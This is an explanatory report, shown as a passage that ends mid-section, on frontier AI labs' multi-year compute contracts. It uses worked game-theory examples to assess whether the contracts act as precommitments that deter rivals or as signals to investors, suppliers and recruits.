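# Compute Purchase Commitments as Precommitment in the Frontier AI Race

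## What labs have promised to buy, and what makes a promise a precommitment

A compute commitment is a multi-year agreement by an AI lab to buy or rent computing capacity. "Compute" means the chips, data centers and power that labs use to train AI models, run them for customers and do research on them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have signed the largest of these agreements, several worth more than $100 billion each. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), the two labs hold about 89% of all signed contracts for AI computing power.

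These sums are very large next to what the labs earn. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A firm that promises to spend hundreds of billions before it has the income may be buying scarce compute early. It may also be doing what economists call precommitment, which means taking a visible, hard-to-reverse step that changes what the firm will later want to do and therefore what others expect of it. The difference matters for the pace of AI development, because precommitments could discourage rivals or leave a lab unable to slow down when it would like to.

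### Why labs buy years ahead

Most labs rent their compute. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, when OpenAI or Anthropic signs a partnership, it usually gets reserved time on chips, along with networking and storage, while the cloud company keeps the building. Meta is an exception because it owns most of its data centers, though it leases more than it used to.

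Whoever owns the building, somebody has to order the parts long before a model can run on them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced chips, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta order from the chip designer Nvidia years ahead. Buildings and power take even longer. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should come online in 2028, and construction should run through 2032, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The developer also has to build a $33 billion power plant and the lines to connect it. To get some of its power faster, Anthropic took over a Texas firm's existing orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, a $3.4 billion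 deal according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*.

A lab has to choose its computing capacity before it knows its demand. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab loses customers to competitors if it buys too little, and its revenue may not cover its bills if it buys too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand was weak.

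Price also favors longer contracts. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and blamed it mainly on two items, the larger of which was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found in suppliers' disclosures that contracts of three to six months brought one supplier about $40 million per megawatt per year, while five-year contracts brought other suppliers between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The comparison is rough because the builders and sites differ, but even the top of the five-year range is less than half the short-term price.

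Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic while building competing AI products. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A long contract gives the lab a legal claim on capacity that the supplier might otherwise keep.

### Five kinds of promise

News reports use "commitment" for promises of very different strength.

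Under a minimum-spend (or take-or-pay) contract, the lab owes a stated sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, for example, requires it to spend at least $110.0 billion by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, based on Anthropic's prospectus). Many cloud contracts have no such minimum. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

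A data center lease gives the lab a building and its power supply, often for far longer than a cloud contract lasts, and the chips inside can change several times over the term. OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for 20 years. Its landlord, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank and also builds for OpenAI in Texas. SB Energy put its backlog of future business at about $439 billion in a filing that Cape Fear Advisors examined in an earlier instalment of the same series. SB Energy expected to book only about $1 billion of that within 24 months and described the whole figure as "a hypothetical estimate".

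In a chip lease, a financing company buys the processors and rents them to the lab, so the financing company carries the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of borrowing for a company set up to buy TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion in notes that pay Anthropic's rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 9% interest compounds instead of being due in cash.

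A letter of intent states planned terms but usually doesn't bind either side to complete the deal. OpenAI and Nvidia announced one in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and an Nvidia investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI, leaving the binding agreement for later.

An announced target is the weakest kind of promise. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a venture that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, but nobody could have sued them for spending less. Targets can lead to contracts, though. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, worth about $300 billion, grew out of Stargate.

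### The largest agreements

Anthropic's prospectus gives fairly exact figures, which Sean (2026) set out contract by contract in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. OpenAI has made no such filing, so outsiders piece its figures together from suppliers' reports and company announcements. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimate that OpenAI's three biggest contracts usually run five to eight years, according to a Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

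| Buyer | Supplier | Face value | Length | Year signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | usually 5–8 years | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about $250 billion | usually 5–8 years | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion | usually 5–8 years | 2025, later enlarged |
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 2026 |
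| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036 | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to mid-2033 | 2025 |
| Meta | all suppliers together | $65.2 billion | several contracts | to November 2026 |
| xAI | not among the four largest buyers | – | – | – |

Meta's contracts are small relative to its size because it builds so much of its own compute. xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded, is now part of SpaceX, which rents chips it owns to Anthropic.

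The face values cover long periods. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly, and Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver working capacity. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due across all its purchases and leases in the twelve months after September 2026, with the last payments due in 2045.

Published totals of Anthropic's commitments differ widely because they include different things. On the day Anthropic's prospectus came out, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini, writing for the same magazine that day, added $417 billion of contracts to the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google chips between 2028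 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. AIStockWire's total of $671.5 billion includes ceilings at full value but leaves out data center leases, because a tenant often resells leased space as cloud compute and the same money would be counted twice. Anthropic's own total, $900.9 billion, includes an estimated $451.2 billion of payments on leases that had not yet started.

OpenAI's totals vary for similar reasons. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion at face value. Bernstein estimated that OpenAI would spend $614 billion by 2030 if every contract ran to plan. Counts from late 2025 passed $1 trillion because they added chip plans with Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, including some for which the companies had given no price. A headline total is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a lab has committed itself.

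### Schelling's idea of commitment

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the classic account of why anyone would want to be bound by a commitment. Schelling showed that giving up an option, which ordinarily leaves a person worse off, can leave them better off in bargaining and conflict, where the outcome depends on what the other side expects.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay no more than $16,000. He can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still come out $2,000 ahead at $18,000. Suppose the buyer then signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $18,000 he would gain $2,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. If he shows the seller the signed bet, and the seller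 would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the seller gives in.

The buyer would lose money on the bet if he paid a high price, which is why he doesn't have to pay one. The tactic fails if the seller never learns of the bet or if the buyer can quietly cancel it. It can also backfire if the seller has made a similar bet on a minimum of $18,000, because then neither can give in and there is no sale.

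This gives three tests for a compute contract: whether it is visible, whether it is costly to reverse, and whether it changes what the lab will later want to do.

Rivals can see that a lab has made a very large commitment, but they often can't see how firm it is. Anthropic signed its cloud agreement with Google in March 2026. One press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, while the minimum in the October prospectus was about $114.5 billion (since raised) over a little more than seven. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures covered the same agreements. For most of OpenAI's contract value, public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel.

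The cost of backing out of a commitment depends on the sunk cost, the part of the bill the lab cannot recover by cancelling, reselling or reusing what it bought. A commitment's face value is a poor measure of this. If a lab owes $100 billion for capacity it could resell for $90 billion, backing out costs it $10 billion.

The last test, and the easiest to forget, is whether the contract changes what the lab does. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year under a minimum-spend contract, and demand is so weak that the capacity earns only $6 billion. Without the contract, the lab would not rent at that price, because it would lose $4 billion. Under the contract, it loses $10 billion if it leaves the machines idle and $4 billion if it runs them, so it runs them if it can't resell the capacity. A rival who understands the contract can predict this. But if the capacity earns $15 billion, the lab would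 have rented it anyway, and the same contract, though just as public and just as hard to escape, only secures supply and fixes a price. Deciding whether a contract is a precommitment therefore requires knowing both its terms and what the lab would have done without it.

### Four views of the contracts

People interpret these agreements in four ways. Some think early capacity makes rivals hold back, because a lab that has secured chips and power for years leaves competitors less to gain from building. Economists call this capacity preemption. Others see the contracts as signals to investors, suppliers and recruits, since a lab with poor prospects could not afford to make such promises. A third group thinks labs are buying a scarce input in the ordinary way and any strategic effect is incidental. Critics worried about safety argue that the contracts speed up a dangerous race by pushing rivals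 to match them and making it expensive for any lab to slow down. These groups disagree about how much a lab would lose by walking away, whether rivals respond to a large contract by retreating or by signing their own, and whether the lab must use the compute to build more capable models or can use it to serve customers.

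## The case that early capacity makes rivals hold back

A lab that has already paid for several years of chips, buildings and power will almost certainly use them. If a competitor planning its own data center expects to earn too little competing with that capacity, it will build a smaller one or none. People who hold the preemption view think labs sign long compute contracts partly to discourage rivals from building.

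Economists developed this argument by studying factories, mostly between 1977 and 1984, and their models specify fairly precisely when early capacity keeps a rival out. A fast-growing market with chips that age quickly does not meet some of those conditions, but the argument still suggests that early capacity can delay rivals or lead them to plan less capacity of their own.

### Idle factories as a threat

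Michael Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can keep newcomers out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. Part of the plant can stand idle until a rival enters, when the firm starts it up and the price collapses. In an older theory, the incumbent deterred rivals by keeping its price low all the time. Customers do worse in Spence's version because prices are higher and output is lower. The idle plant is also a waste. Spence thought capacity deterred entry partly because it is irreversible, which gives it the same role as the signed bet in Schelling's house example.

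But the incumbent might not start up the idle plant once the rival has paid to enter, because the extra output would push down the price of everything the incumbent sells. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979, published as a journal article in 1980), Avinash Dixit used a model to work out which threats a sensible rival would believe. The incumbent first chooses its capacity, the rival then decides whether to enter, and the firms then choose how much to produce. The incumbent can add capacity later, but it can't get rid of any.

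*Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, traces the effect of early capacity to the incumbent's costs. The incumbent pays only running costs to produce with existing capacity, but must also pay for new capacity to produce more. An incumbent that has already built therefore wants to produce more than one that hasn't. But each extra unit lowers the price of all the others, which limits how much the incumbent wants to produce. Any capacity beyond that limit would stand idle even after the rival entered, so a rival that thinks ahead ignores it.

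### Dixit's argument in numbers

Suppose the market price is 120 minus the total output of two firms. Each unit of capacity costs 30, makes one unit of output, and costs nothing to run. The rival must also spend 450 to enter the market. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

If neither firm can commit in advance, both have a cost of 30 per unit. When the other firm produces x, a firm earns the most by producing (90 − x)/2, which is its best response. Both firms are choosing their best response when each produces 30. The price is then 60, so each firm earns 30 per unit on 30 units, or 900. The rival enters because it has 450 left after paying the entry cost.

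Now the incumbent builds first and can't recover the money. It has spent the 30 per unit whether or not it runs the machines, so its best response rises to (120 − x)/2, while the rival's is still (90 − x)/2. The incumbent therefore produces 50 units and the rival would produce 20. At the resulting price of 50, the rival would earn 20 on each unit, or 400 in total. That doesn't cover the entry cost, so the rival stays out.

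Fifty units is also the most the incumbent can credibly threaten to run. If it built 60 and vowed to run them all, but a rival entered anyway, the incumbent would run only 50, because the last ten would reduce its revenue from the other 50 by more than they earned.

The incumbent can keep the rival out with fewer than 50 units. If it runs x units, the rival can earn at most ((90 − x)/2)², which falls to 450 when x is about 47.6. Without a potential rival, the incumbent would build 45 units and earn 2,025. Building 47.6 instead lowers its profit by only about 7, whereas letting the rival in would leave it with at most about 1,013. Preemption can be so attractive because adding about 2.6 units nearly doubles the incumbent's profit compared with allowing entry.

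The result depends heavily on the entry cost. In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison used three categories from an earlier economist, Joe Bain. Entry is "blockaded" if the incumbent can ignore the rival and still keep it out. In this market that happens when the entry cost is above about 506, because 45 units are enough. Between 400 and 506, the incumbent can deter entry by building a little more than 45. Below 400, no credible amount of capacity is enough, and the incumbent has to accommodate the rival. It still gains from moving first, because it builds 45 units and the rival builds 22.5. Without a commitment, each would have built 30, so the rival builds a quarter less, although total capacity rises from 60 to 67.5.

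Accommodation is the closest match to AI, since the largest competitors are already in the market. The closest thing to an entry cost is what a lab spends on research and training before it has a model worth selling. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, cite estimates of $0.1 billion to $1 billion for a single frontier training run. Research as a whole costs far more, and they use figures of $8.3 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025 and $4.1 billion for Anthropic's. Google and Meta can pay such sums out of their other businesses, but a start-up would have to raise the money from investors who know how much capacity the leaders already hold. Preemption is therefore much more likely to keep out new labs than to drive away the richest existing ones.

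### How much the incumbent can get back

Suppose now that the incumbent could sell unwanted capacity for half of what it paid, instead of recovering nothing. Each unit it runs then costs it the 15 it could have had by selling, so its best response drops to (105 − x)/2, and the most it will credibly run is 40 units. The rival would produce 25 units and earn 625, so it would enter.

| Share of capacity cost the incumbent can recover | Most it will credibly run | Rival's earnings before the entry cost | Does the rival enter? |
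|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 400 | No |
| About 12% | 47.6 | 450 | Breaks even |
| Half | 40 | 625 | Yes |
| All | 30 | 900 | Yes |

Deterrence fails in this market once the incumbent can recover more than about 12% of its spending. The cutoff depends on the entry cost and would be about 24% if entering cost 500, but being able to recover even a modest share can undo a very large commitment. Matilde Machado makes the same point with a smaller example in *The Spence Dixit Model*. A leader that has built 1/2 a unit would rather have only 3/8 once its rival builds 1/4. It would shrink if it could, and the rival would know that before entering.

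A minimum-spend contract puts a lab in the incumbent's position just as well as owning the machines would, because the lab then pays almost nothing extra to use them. A contract that lets the lab cancel and avoid half of the remaining payments puts it in the third row of the table. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX belong near the bottom of the table once the 90-day exit becomes available.

Dixit's model also gives a reason to doubt that labs sign for more compute than they can use in order to deter rivals. In the model, the incumbent never leaves capacity idle, because capacity it wouldn't run has no effect on the rival. Economists have since found exceptions. The AUEB notes mention one by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in which demand has an unusual shape and a firm wants to produce more when its rival does. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues,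 2000) describes an exception more relevant to data centers. In that model, capacity takes time to build, the firms then compete on price, and the incumbent may keep some capacity idle while it deters entry. Data centers take years to build, so some spare compute might discourage a rival.

### When to build big and when to stay small

Real firms add capacity gradually. In *Capital as a Commitment* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied two firms that do so at a limited speed in a market of constant size. According to *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (2015), by Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, this work found that in some outcomes the firm with the head start becomes the leader and the other a smaller follower, much as in the example above. In others the incumbent can stop the follower from investing, which leaves the market less competitive. The speed limit fits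 AI well because chip factories and power companies can supply only so much each year, so a lab that is a year behind can't simply pay to catch up.

In a 1984 article, Fudenberg and Tirole went on to ask when a firm should build more than it otherwise would and when it should build less. They concluded that it depends on how the rival will react. Ellison explains this by calling an investment "tough" if it lowers the rival's profit. To keep a rival out, a firm should overinvest in whatever is tough. If the rival will be in the market anyway, the firm has to consider what the rival will do next.

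If the firms compete by choosing quantities, a firm with more cheap capacity will produce more, its rival will respond by producing less, and the firm gains. The right strategy is what Fudenberg and Tirole called the "top dog", which *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* illustrates with the advice to "enter in a big way, so Sony will stay out". If the firms compete on price, cheap capacity can backfire. The rival expects the firm to cut its price and cuts its own, and both earn less. The firm would have done better with the "puppy dog" strategy of staying small and unthreatening. A lab with billions of dollars of prepaid compute could easily start such a price war.

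AI labs compete mostly by releasing better models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales there from February 2024 to October 2026. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a paid model was on sale, and price changes explained almost none of older models' customer losses. About four-fifths of the market share that a top model lost in its first year went to newer models from other labs.

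Zhang and colleagues also estimated that when a rival's model improves, a lab gains less from improving its own, as long as the lab's model has less than 68% of the market; the largest share in their data was 47%. This kind of competition resembles competition in quantities, where one firm's large capacity leads its rivals to cut back, so the finding favors the preemption view. The estimate holds prices fixed, though, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily. The data also exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT directly.

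Ellison's lecture also describes Fudenberg and Tirole's way of separating strategy from ordinary purchasing, which is to compare what a firm builds with what it would have built if its rival couldn't see. In the numerical example with a low entry cost, the incumbent would build 30 units in secret and 45 in public, so 15 units are strategic. Likewise, the strategic part of a compute contract is whatever the lab would not have agreed to in secret. This part should be small when rivals can't see the terms, which is often the case.

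Newcomers can commit to capacity too. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Bagwell and Ramey (1996) added fixed costs to Dixit's model that firms could avoid by leaving the market. An entrant can then commit to so much capacity that it would be profitable only if the incumbent left, and the incumbent, understanding this, leaves. To prevent this, the incumbent usually has to start with less capacity than it would like. Frontier labs have fixed costs of this sort, because a lab could save billions in research spending by giving up on frontier models. A well-funded latecomer could therefore use a giant contract to try to drive out the labs that signed first.

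### Markets that keep growing

In Dixit's model, the market appears once, demand is fixed, and capacity lasts forever, so after both firms have built, they have nothing left to compete for. In *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (2009), Robert Novy-Marx showed that Dixit's conclusions depend heavily on these assumptions. He modeled a large and a small firm that can invest at any time, while demand grows unpredictably and capital wears out.

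The small firm now has a reason not to hold back, because if it stays small today, the large firm will take tomorrow's growth as well. So the small firm invests more than the current market alone would justify, and its capacity is just as irreversible as the large firm's. The large firm can see that expanding further would lower the price without making its rival retreat, so preemption is no longer profitable. Novy-Marx found several possible outcomes of this kind. In the one that is best for both firms, each invests as if it had no influence on the other's plans. In the earlier example, the firms go back to 30 units each.

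He found that the leader's advantage is limited even in a market that never changes. With the type of demand he assumed, the follower ends up with 38% to 50% of the market when demand is elastic, meaning a lower price raises total revenue. When demand is inelastic, the follower builds more in response to the leader's capacity.

Novy-Marx concluded that a leader can profitably shut out a rival in this way only if demand is certain and doesn't grow, and capital doesn't wear out. AI meets none of these conditions. The number of tokens (word fragments that models read and write) passing through OpenRouter rose from 12 billion a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Labs can't predict their own demand, and chips lose value within a few years. If Novy-Marx is right, no lab can permanently shut out the others with capacity alone. He doesn't deny that moving first can help in other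 ways, for instance when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Delaying a rival could be worth a great deal even if the rival eventually enters. Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort (2015) were the first to model competing firms that choose both when and how much to invest under uncertain demand. Both firms in their model were newcomers. Huisman and Kort then worked with Huberts and others on a model in which one firm already has some capacity. Demand tends to rise over time in that model, so the incumbent can delay the entrant but not keep it out forever.

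The length of the wait depends on how full the market is. If Q is the incumbent's capacity as a fraction of the amount that would drive the price to zero, the entrant waits until demand reaches a level proportional to 1/(1 − Q), and then builds an amount proportional to 1 − Q. If the incumbent expands from Q = 0.2 to Q = 0.5, the demand level at which the entrant builds rises by 60%, and the amount it builds falls by 37.5%. If demand doubled every year, this would delay the entrant by about eight months, which is a long time in AI. The model assumes much slower growth, so the figure gives only a sense of scale.

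The model's most surprising result is that an incumbent threatened by a rival builds less than it would without one. Getting in first matters more to it than size, so it builds sooner, while demand is still fairly low. Labs have signed contracts that are both early and very large. The model would predict early contracts from a lab trying to delay its rivals, but their size is easier to explain if the lab expects a lot of customers.

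The order changes if firms can't choose the size of their investment. The entrant then invests first, because new capacity would lower the price of what the incumbent already sells, and the entrant has no existing sales to protect. Developers usually deliver a data center campus in stages, as with OpenAI's site in Ohio, though it can look like an investment of fixed size. Richard Ruble (2019), in *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost*, found that a firm able to invest in small steps builds just enough to keep its rival on the brink of entering. When the price of capital fluctuates more, the firm puts off completing its investment, because waiting might get it a better price. Chip rental prices vary a lot, which gives labs a reason to sign for compute in stages too.

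Uncertainty about demand also weakens the case for deterrence. Huberts and colleagues cite earlier studies in which high uncertainty made it less attractive to keep rivals out and more attractive to let them enter.

### Chips that age

Capacity can discourage a rival only while it is still productive. Large technology companies write off their servers over five or six years, which Zhang and colleagues convert into an annual loss of roughly 24% to 28% of the servers' value. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers, citing the pace of AI progress. These estimates are based on accounting lives, and servers could actually lose value faster or slower.

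Even the accounting rate would matter a lot in the numerical example. If a quarter of the incumbent's 50 units have become useless by the time the rival decides, the incumbent has 37.5 left, and the rival would enter and earn about 689. At these rates, the incumbent's capacity would fall below the 47.6 units needed to deter the rival after about two months. The incumbent could buy replacements, but it would pay 30 for each, just as the rival does, so the rival gets another chance to move first every time chips need replacing.

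The latecomer has a second advantage because new chips are better than old ones. Suppose progress lets the rival build capacity for 20 a unit when the incumbent paid 30. Even if the incumbent held 50 units and could recover none of their cost, the rival would enter and earn about 711, and the incumbent would leave some of its older machines idle. A lab that buys early to preempt others therefore risks owning the most expensive capacity in the market.

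Fast aging does strengthen commitment in one way. If old chips sell for very little, the lab can't recover much by leaving, which matters a lot in the table above. So chips may bind a lab tightly, but only for a few years.

How long a compute contract can discourage rivals therefore depends on what the lab has promised to buy. A contract for particular machines loses its effect as they age, even if the lab keeps paying for them. The effect can last much longer if the contract sets a minimum in dollars and lets the lab spend it on each new generation of chips, as a cloud contract might. Buildings and power connections last longest, since they outlive several generations of chips. This makes the preemption view more convincing for sites and electricity than for chips, especially if a lab that secures scarce power leaves less of it for others.

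### Whether a lead in models lasts

A finished model is a very weak commitment for discouraging rivals. Zhang and colleagues found that a top model on OpenRouter loses half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Customers leave as competing models improve.

A developer's overall lead lasts longer than any single model, because data, methods and infrastructure carry over to the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer whose release puts it ahead of the other leading labs loses about 40% to 50% of that lead in a year, although the estimate is imprecise. Some developers stay ahead for much longer by releasing repeatedly. Anthropic, for example, had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. This persistence is probably the best reply to the point about aging. A lab with a secure supply of compute can credibly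 tell its rivals to expect a long series of strong models, and a rival might well decide that it can't keep up.

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this in a model of two competing developers, and found that small leads bring large gains in market share. A developer with 27% of the market rises to 46% if it gets 0.3 standard deviations ahead, which is about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, and drops to 14% if it falls the same distance behind. When the developers could invest continuously, the one that was behind invested almost nothing, as the preemption view predicts. When the two were level, the model did not reach a stable outcome, because each developer wanted either to jump ahead or to fall back.

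Real labs release AI models one at a time, and when Zhang and colleagues added this to the model, the leader could no longer keep its lead. Each month the developers decided whether to pay for a new release. If a release cost between 0.4% and 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, the lead changed hands 8 to 12 times a year. At 1% to 3% the researchers found no stable pattern, and at 4% to 6% the lead changed hands two or three times a year. The developer that had fallen behind kept regaining the lead because a new release put it ahead at once. However, both developers paid the same price for a release and neither could secure compute in advance, so we can't infer from the model what would happen if one lab had secured far more compute than the other.

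## The case that the contracts are signals to investors, suppliers and recruits

A frontier lab needs investors to fund it, chip and power companies to build plants, and researchers to leave other jobs, all for models that don't exist yet. The lab knows more about its prospects than they do and has an obvious reason to exaggerate. On the signalling view, labs sign huge compute contracts mainly to convince these outsiders that their prospects are good. The argument is that a lab that privately doubted itself wouldn't dare sign, so outsiders can treat the contract as evidence of confidence.

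The signaling argument doesn't require rivals to retreat. Growing demand and aging chips, which badly weaken the preemption argument, weaken this one only slightly. It depends much more on who would pay if the lab failed.

### What makes a promise informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how employers can identify able applicants before seeing them work. In its example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. Education does not raise either group's output, but y units of it cost the more productive applicants y/2 and the others y.

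Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to anyone without it. If they require 1.5 units of education, less able applicants would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. Able applicants spend only 0.75, so they do. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. A signal therefore works only if it costs less for those who have the quality it is supposed to reveal, which Spence called the critical assumption.

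Signing a compute contract has a higher expected cost for a weak lab than for a strong one because the weak lab is more likely to fail. Suppose that being seen as strong is worth 30 to a lab, because it can then raise money and hire more cheaply, and that the contract costs the lab 100 if it fails after signing. If a strong lab fails with probability 0.1 and a weak one with probability 0.6, the expected cost of signing is 10 for the strong lab and 60 for the weak one. Signing would leave the strong lab 20 better off and the weak lab 30 worse off, so only the strong lab signs.

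This assumes that labs know their own chances. A weak lab that believes it is strong will sign too, so a contract can only reveal what a lab's leaders believe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has more or less accused his competitors of this kind of mistake. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes him saying on a podcast in February 2026 that some companies "don't really understand the risks they're taking". As a competitor, Amodei isn't a neutral judge, but if he was right, their contracts were weak evidence of their quality.

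### When bankruptcy limits the loss

A company can't lose more than it has. If bankruptcy caps the lab's loss at 20, the expected cost of signing falls to 2 for the strong lab and 12 for the weak one. Both costs are below 30, so both labs sign, and observers can't use the contract to tell them apart.

| What the lab loses if it fails | Expected cost, strong lab | Expected cost, weak lab | Who signs? |
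|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 12 | Both |
| 50 | 5 | 30 | Strong lab; weak lab breaks even |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | Strong lab only |
| 300 | 30 | 180 | Strong lab breaks even |

The contract separates the labs only when the loss at stake is between 50 and 300. A bigger contract doesn't help once the cap applies, because a lab with $50 billion loses $50 billion whether it owes $100 billion or $300 billion.

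Labs might keep signing even after outsiders can no longer use the contracts to tell strong labs from weak ones. Suppose half of all labs are strong and every lab signs. Outsiders then treat each signer as average, which is worth perhaps 15 to the lab, instead of the 30 it would get from being seen as strong. A weak lab still gains 3 by signing, and if it didn't sign, everyone would know it was weak.

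If a lab fails with a loss of 100 and its own share is capped at 20, its suppliers and lenders lose the other 80. Their expected loss is 8 on a strong lab and 48 on a weak one, so they have a good reason to investigate before they agree. A supplier's decision to risk its own money may therefore give outsiders better evidence about a lab than the lab's signature does, provided the supplier hasn't passed the risk on to somebody else.

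It is hard to say how low the cap is for the real labs. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in April 2026, so on paper its shareholders had a great deal to lose. But the leaders of a weak lab know its shares are worth less than investors think, so the labs that a signal is supposed to deter have the least to lose.

### Investors

OpenAI announced deals with Oracle and Nvidia in September 2025. The Financial Times columnist Waters, in *Openai Is Upping The Ante Massively*, called them "a calculated display of self-confidence". He thought OpenAI wanted customers, employees and partners to know that it still led the field, while its technical lead was shrinking and it was going through a messy corporate restructuring. He also saw the deals as the start of a huge fundraising effort.

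The timing makes sense for a signal, since a lab needs one most when people have begun to doubt it. But a lab in real trouble would want to make the same announcements, and much of what OpenAI announced that month cost it little. Waters put the total at about $1 trillion "back of the envelope" and doubted how much of it anyone would ever build. The Nvidia deal was a letter of intent, and the first $10 billion of Nvidia's investment wasn't due until the first data center was running. Economists call an announcement that costs nothing to make or withdraw "cheap talk", and by Spence's argument, investors have no reason to believe it.

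Oracle's shares soared after its deal with OpenAI, while Nvidia's early gains soon faded. The buyers of Oracle shares must have thought OpenAI had a fair chance of paying. But they were valuing Oracle's future sales, so we can't tell from the share price whether anyone became more willing to invest in OpenAI.

In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", arguing that it had a computing advantage over Anthropic. According to Kim, who reviewed the memo, it put OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Ghaffary, in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI expected its own capacity to be in the "low-double-digit range" in 2027 and about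 30 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI also mocked Anthropic's caution as "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Anthropic responded by pointing to an earlier statement in which its finance chief, Krishna Rao, described a new deal with Google and Broadcom as part of a "disciplined approach".

The memo is also cheap talk, so any costly signal has to come from the contracts behind it, and those didn't yet cover the whole plan. OpenAI told investors it had identified a little over 8 of the 30 gigawatts, and a source told Kim that OpenAI could see where another 14 would come from. Much of the memo also made a different argument, that labs short of compute would be unable to serve their customers. An investor could accept that argument without inferring anything from OpenAI's willingness to take risks.

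Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI shortly before the memo, in the largest private fundraising ever. The memo can't have caused that investment, although the big contracts were already public and may have helped. Within days of the memo, some investors were questioning the company's valuation and its changes of strategy, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, answered that the new money gave the company "max flexibility, max optionality". Investors may well like that answer, but stressing flexibility is close to the opposite of impressing them by giving up options.

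Investors also had better evidence than the contracts. Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and had passed $30 billion by the time of the memo, with less compute than OpenAI. As the labs' revenues become easier to see, their contracts should matter less as signals, just as a diploma matters less to an employer who can watch somebody work.

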